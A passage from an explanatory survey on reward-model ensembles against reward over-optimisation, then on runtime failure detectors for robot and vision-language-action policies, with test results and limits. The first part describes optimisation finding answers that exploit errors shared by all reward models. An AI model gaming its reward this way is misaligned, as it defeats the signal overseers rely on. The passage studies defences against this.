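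where $\bar{R}$ is the average and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose three reward models give one answer scores of 5, 5 and 6 and another answer 9, 8 and 1. The second answer has the higher average, 6.0 against 5.3. Its minimum is only 1, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ its penalised score is −0.3, compared with 5.2 for the first answer. The minimum and the penalised average therefore both choose the first answer.

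In one test, the program generated up to 12,500 answers per question and kept the one with the highest score. Scoring by the minimum or the penalised average led to no over-optimisation, but scoring by the plain average did when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In the other test, reinforcement learning changed the language model itself. The minimum and the penalised average both reduced over-optimisation, but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. They never did worse than a single reward model.

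The main results used reward models with 44 million weights, tiny by current standards, although the findings held as the models grew within the range tested. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduces the problem in OPT models with 1.3 billion weights. One reward model with three separate output layers did about as well as three complete reward models. OPT dates from 2022, so this result doesn't show that the benefit of ensembling carries over to current models.

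No way of combining the scores corrects an error that all members share. If every reward model overrates long answers, the minimum score is also too high, and there is no disagreement to penalise. The problem is worse under optimisation than in a classifier, because optimisation searches for such answers. If one answer in 1,000 exploits a shared error, a sample of 12,500 contains about 12 such answers, and the program may well choose one. The tests could also miss errors that the gold model shares, because answers that exploit them would count as improvements.

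### Warning that a robot is about to fail

Many robot policies learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. Such a policy receives camera images and the robot's joint positions, plans a short series of movements, carries out some of them and plans again. A monitor has to raise an alarm early enough for the robot to stop, go back a step or ask for help. The labels used to train the monitor are usually coarse, because people record whether a whole run succeeded, not when it went wrong.

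Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, built FAIL-Detect, a failure detector trained only on successful runs. They compared several scores, and a new one, logpZO, gave the most consistent results. A network learns to transform the observations from successful runs into random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. The score for a new observation is the squared length of its transformed version, so an observation that ends up far from the centre is suspicious. Unlike Glow's density, logpZO leaves out how much the transformation stretches space, which is hard to estimate.

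The alarm threshold changes during the task:

$$\text{threshold}_t = \mu_t + h_t$$

where $\mu_t$ is the average score of successful runs at time $t$ and $h_t$ is a margin. Conformal prediction sets the margin so that a new successful run stays below the threshold from start to finish with a chosen probability. The guarantee thus covers the whole run instead of each frame. It requires the new run to resemble the calibration runs.

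Xu and colleagues tested four simulated tasks with 2,000 runs and two tasks on a two-armed robot, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill, with 50 runs. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing gives 50 percent. The best-performing score in each setting averaged about 76 percent in simulation and 74 percent on the robot. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the best score was chosen after the results were known.

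Xu and colleagues also changed the conditions, for example by crumpling the towel and placing an unfamiliar spatula beside it. With thresholds set under ordinary conditions, most detectors flagged many of the successful runs on the real robot, and sometimes nearly all. Recalibrating on successful runs from the new conditions helped, but engineers can do that only for conditions they already know about. The researchers add that many of the flagged successes were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm.

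### Policies for many tasks

False alarms in new conditions are a bigger problem for vision-language-action models, which follow written instructions and can attempt tasks they weren't trained on. *SAFE* (2025) argues that treating every unseen situation as a failure is too restrictive for these policies. They succeed on 30 to 60 percent of new tasks, so an alarm on every new task would often be wrong.

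The SAFE detector therefore learns from failed runs as well as successful ones. A small network reads the policy's final features at each step and outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the detector adds these numbers up over the run. Training raises the total for failed runs and lowers it for successful ones. The threshold again varies over time, with a margin set using successful runs of known tasks.

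The tests covered three policies, OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST, and included tasks held out of training. In simulation, the best version of SAFE averaged an AUROC of 78.0 percent on the unseen tasks, compared with 73.9 percent for the best alternative, a nearest-neighbour distance. The Mahalanobis distance fell from 80.3 percent on known tasks to 67.5 percent on unseen ones. Scores based on token probabilities reached 54 to 62 percent. SAFE added less than a millisecond per step. Its false-alarm guarantee doesn't extend to new tasks, because the calibration runs came from known ones.

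Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, criticise the way SAFE uses its labels. A robot may grasp a carrot correctly and drop it ten seconds later, but SAFE's training treats the successful grasp as part of the failure. Their detector instead compares the highest score in a failed run with the highest score in a successful one. The penalty for a pair of runs is

$$\max\left(0,\; m - \max_t s_t^{\text{fail}} + \max_t s_t^{\text{success}}\right)$$

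With a margin $m$ of 0.5 and highest scores of 0.7 and 0.4, the penalty is 0.2. Only the highest-scoring step of each run counts, so the ordinary steps before a failure don't have to score high. A second penalty encourages scores to stay higher after their sharpest rise than before it.

Park and colleagues also reran the 2025 methods on a newer policy, π0.5. The table gives balanced accuracy on tasks the detectors hadn't learned from. VLABench is a simulation, and the other two columns come from a real robot arm.

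| Detector | VLABench | Cubes | Kitchen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.611 | 0.681 | 0.630 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.704 | 0.658 | 0.644 |
| logpZO | 0.674 | 0.660 | 0.837 |
| SAFE | 0.641 | 0.797 | 0.878 |
| Hide-and-Seek | 0.713 | 0.914 | 0.972 |

SAFE outperformed nearest neighbours on the real robot but not in the simulation. Hide-and-Seek outperformed nearest neighbours in the simulation, but by a margin well within the variation between repeated runs. The thresholds allowed false alarms on 15 to 25 percent of successful runs, which might be acceptable for a robot that can pause and ask for help but would be far too many for a car.

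### Inconsistent plans and changed conditions

In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) again use no failed runs for training, and combine two signals. One is the Mahalanobis distance of the policy's final features from the training data. The other measures how much successive plans disagree. If the robot plans ten movements and carries out five, the remaining five overlap with the start of its next plan. Suppose the old plan put the gripper at 10, 12 and 14 centimetres at three overlapping moments and the new one puts it at 10, 9 and 8. The average difference is 3 centimetres. Dividing by the 2 centimetres that the new plan covers gives a score of 1.5, so the same mismatch produces a higher score when the robot moves slowly.

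The detector raises an alarm if either signal exceeds its threshold. Plan consistency worked well when the robot moved jerkily, and feature distance often worked better when the robot repeated the same failed action. Seligmann and colleagues tested π0.5 and a smaller policy, X-VLA, on six real tasks with about 80 runs each. The detector's area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector, ranged from 0.86 to 1.00 for X-VLA and from 0.63 to 0.96 for π0.5. The detector added 1 to 2 percent to the running time.

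A consistency check can miss a robot that moves smoothly and consistently but ignores the instruction, just as it can miss a language model that gives the same wrong answer ten times. A monitor that checks the physical result of the robot's actions may catch such failures. *RAFAIL* (2026) proposes tracking how task-relevant objects relate to each other, without access to the policy's internal features.

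*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested SAFE on a real robot with new objects, clutter, different lighting and reworded instructions. With the π0 policy, SAFE had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.41, averaged over nine threshold settings. Adding runs with deliberately altered scenes and instructions to both training and calibration raised this to 0.54, still below the 0.73 that a detector would score by always predicting failure. With π0-FAST, the same change raised the score from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for always predicting failure.

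This comparison understates the detectors' usefulness. Their average score includes strict thresholds that miss many failures, and the score of 0.73 for constant alarms implies that about 58 percent of the π0 runs failed. F1 also doesn't count the successful runs that a detector correctly leaves alone, whereas a constant alarm would keep a robot from ever finishing a task.
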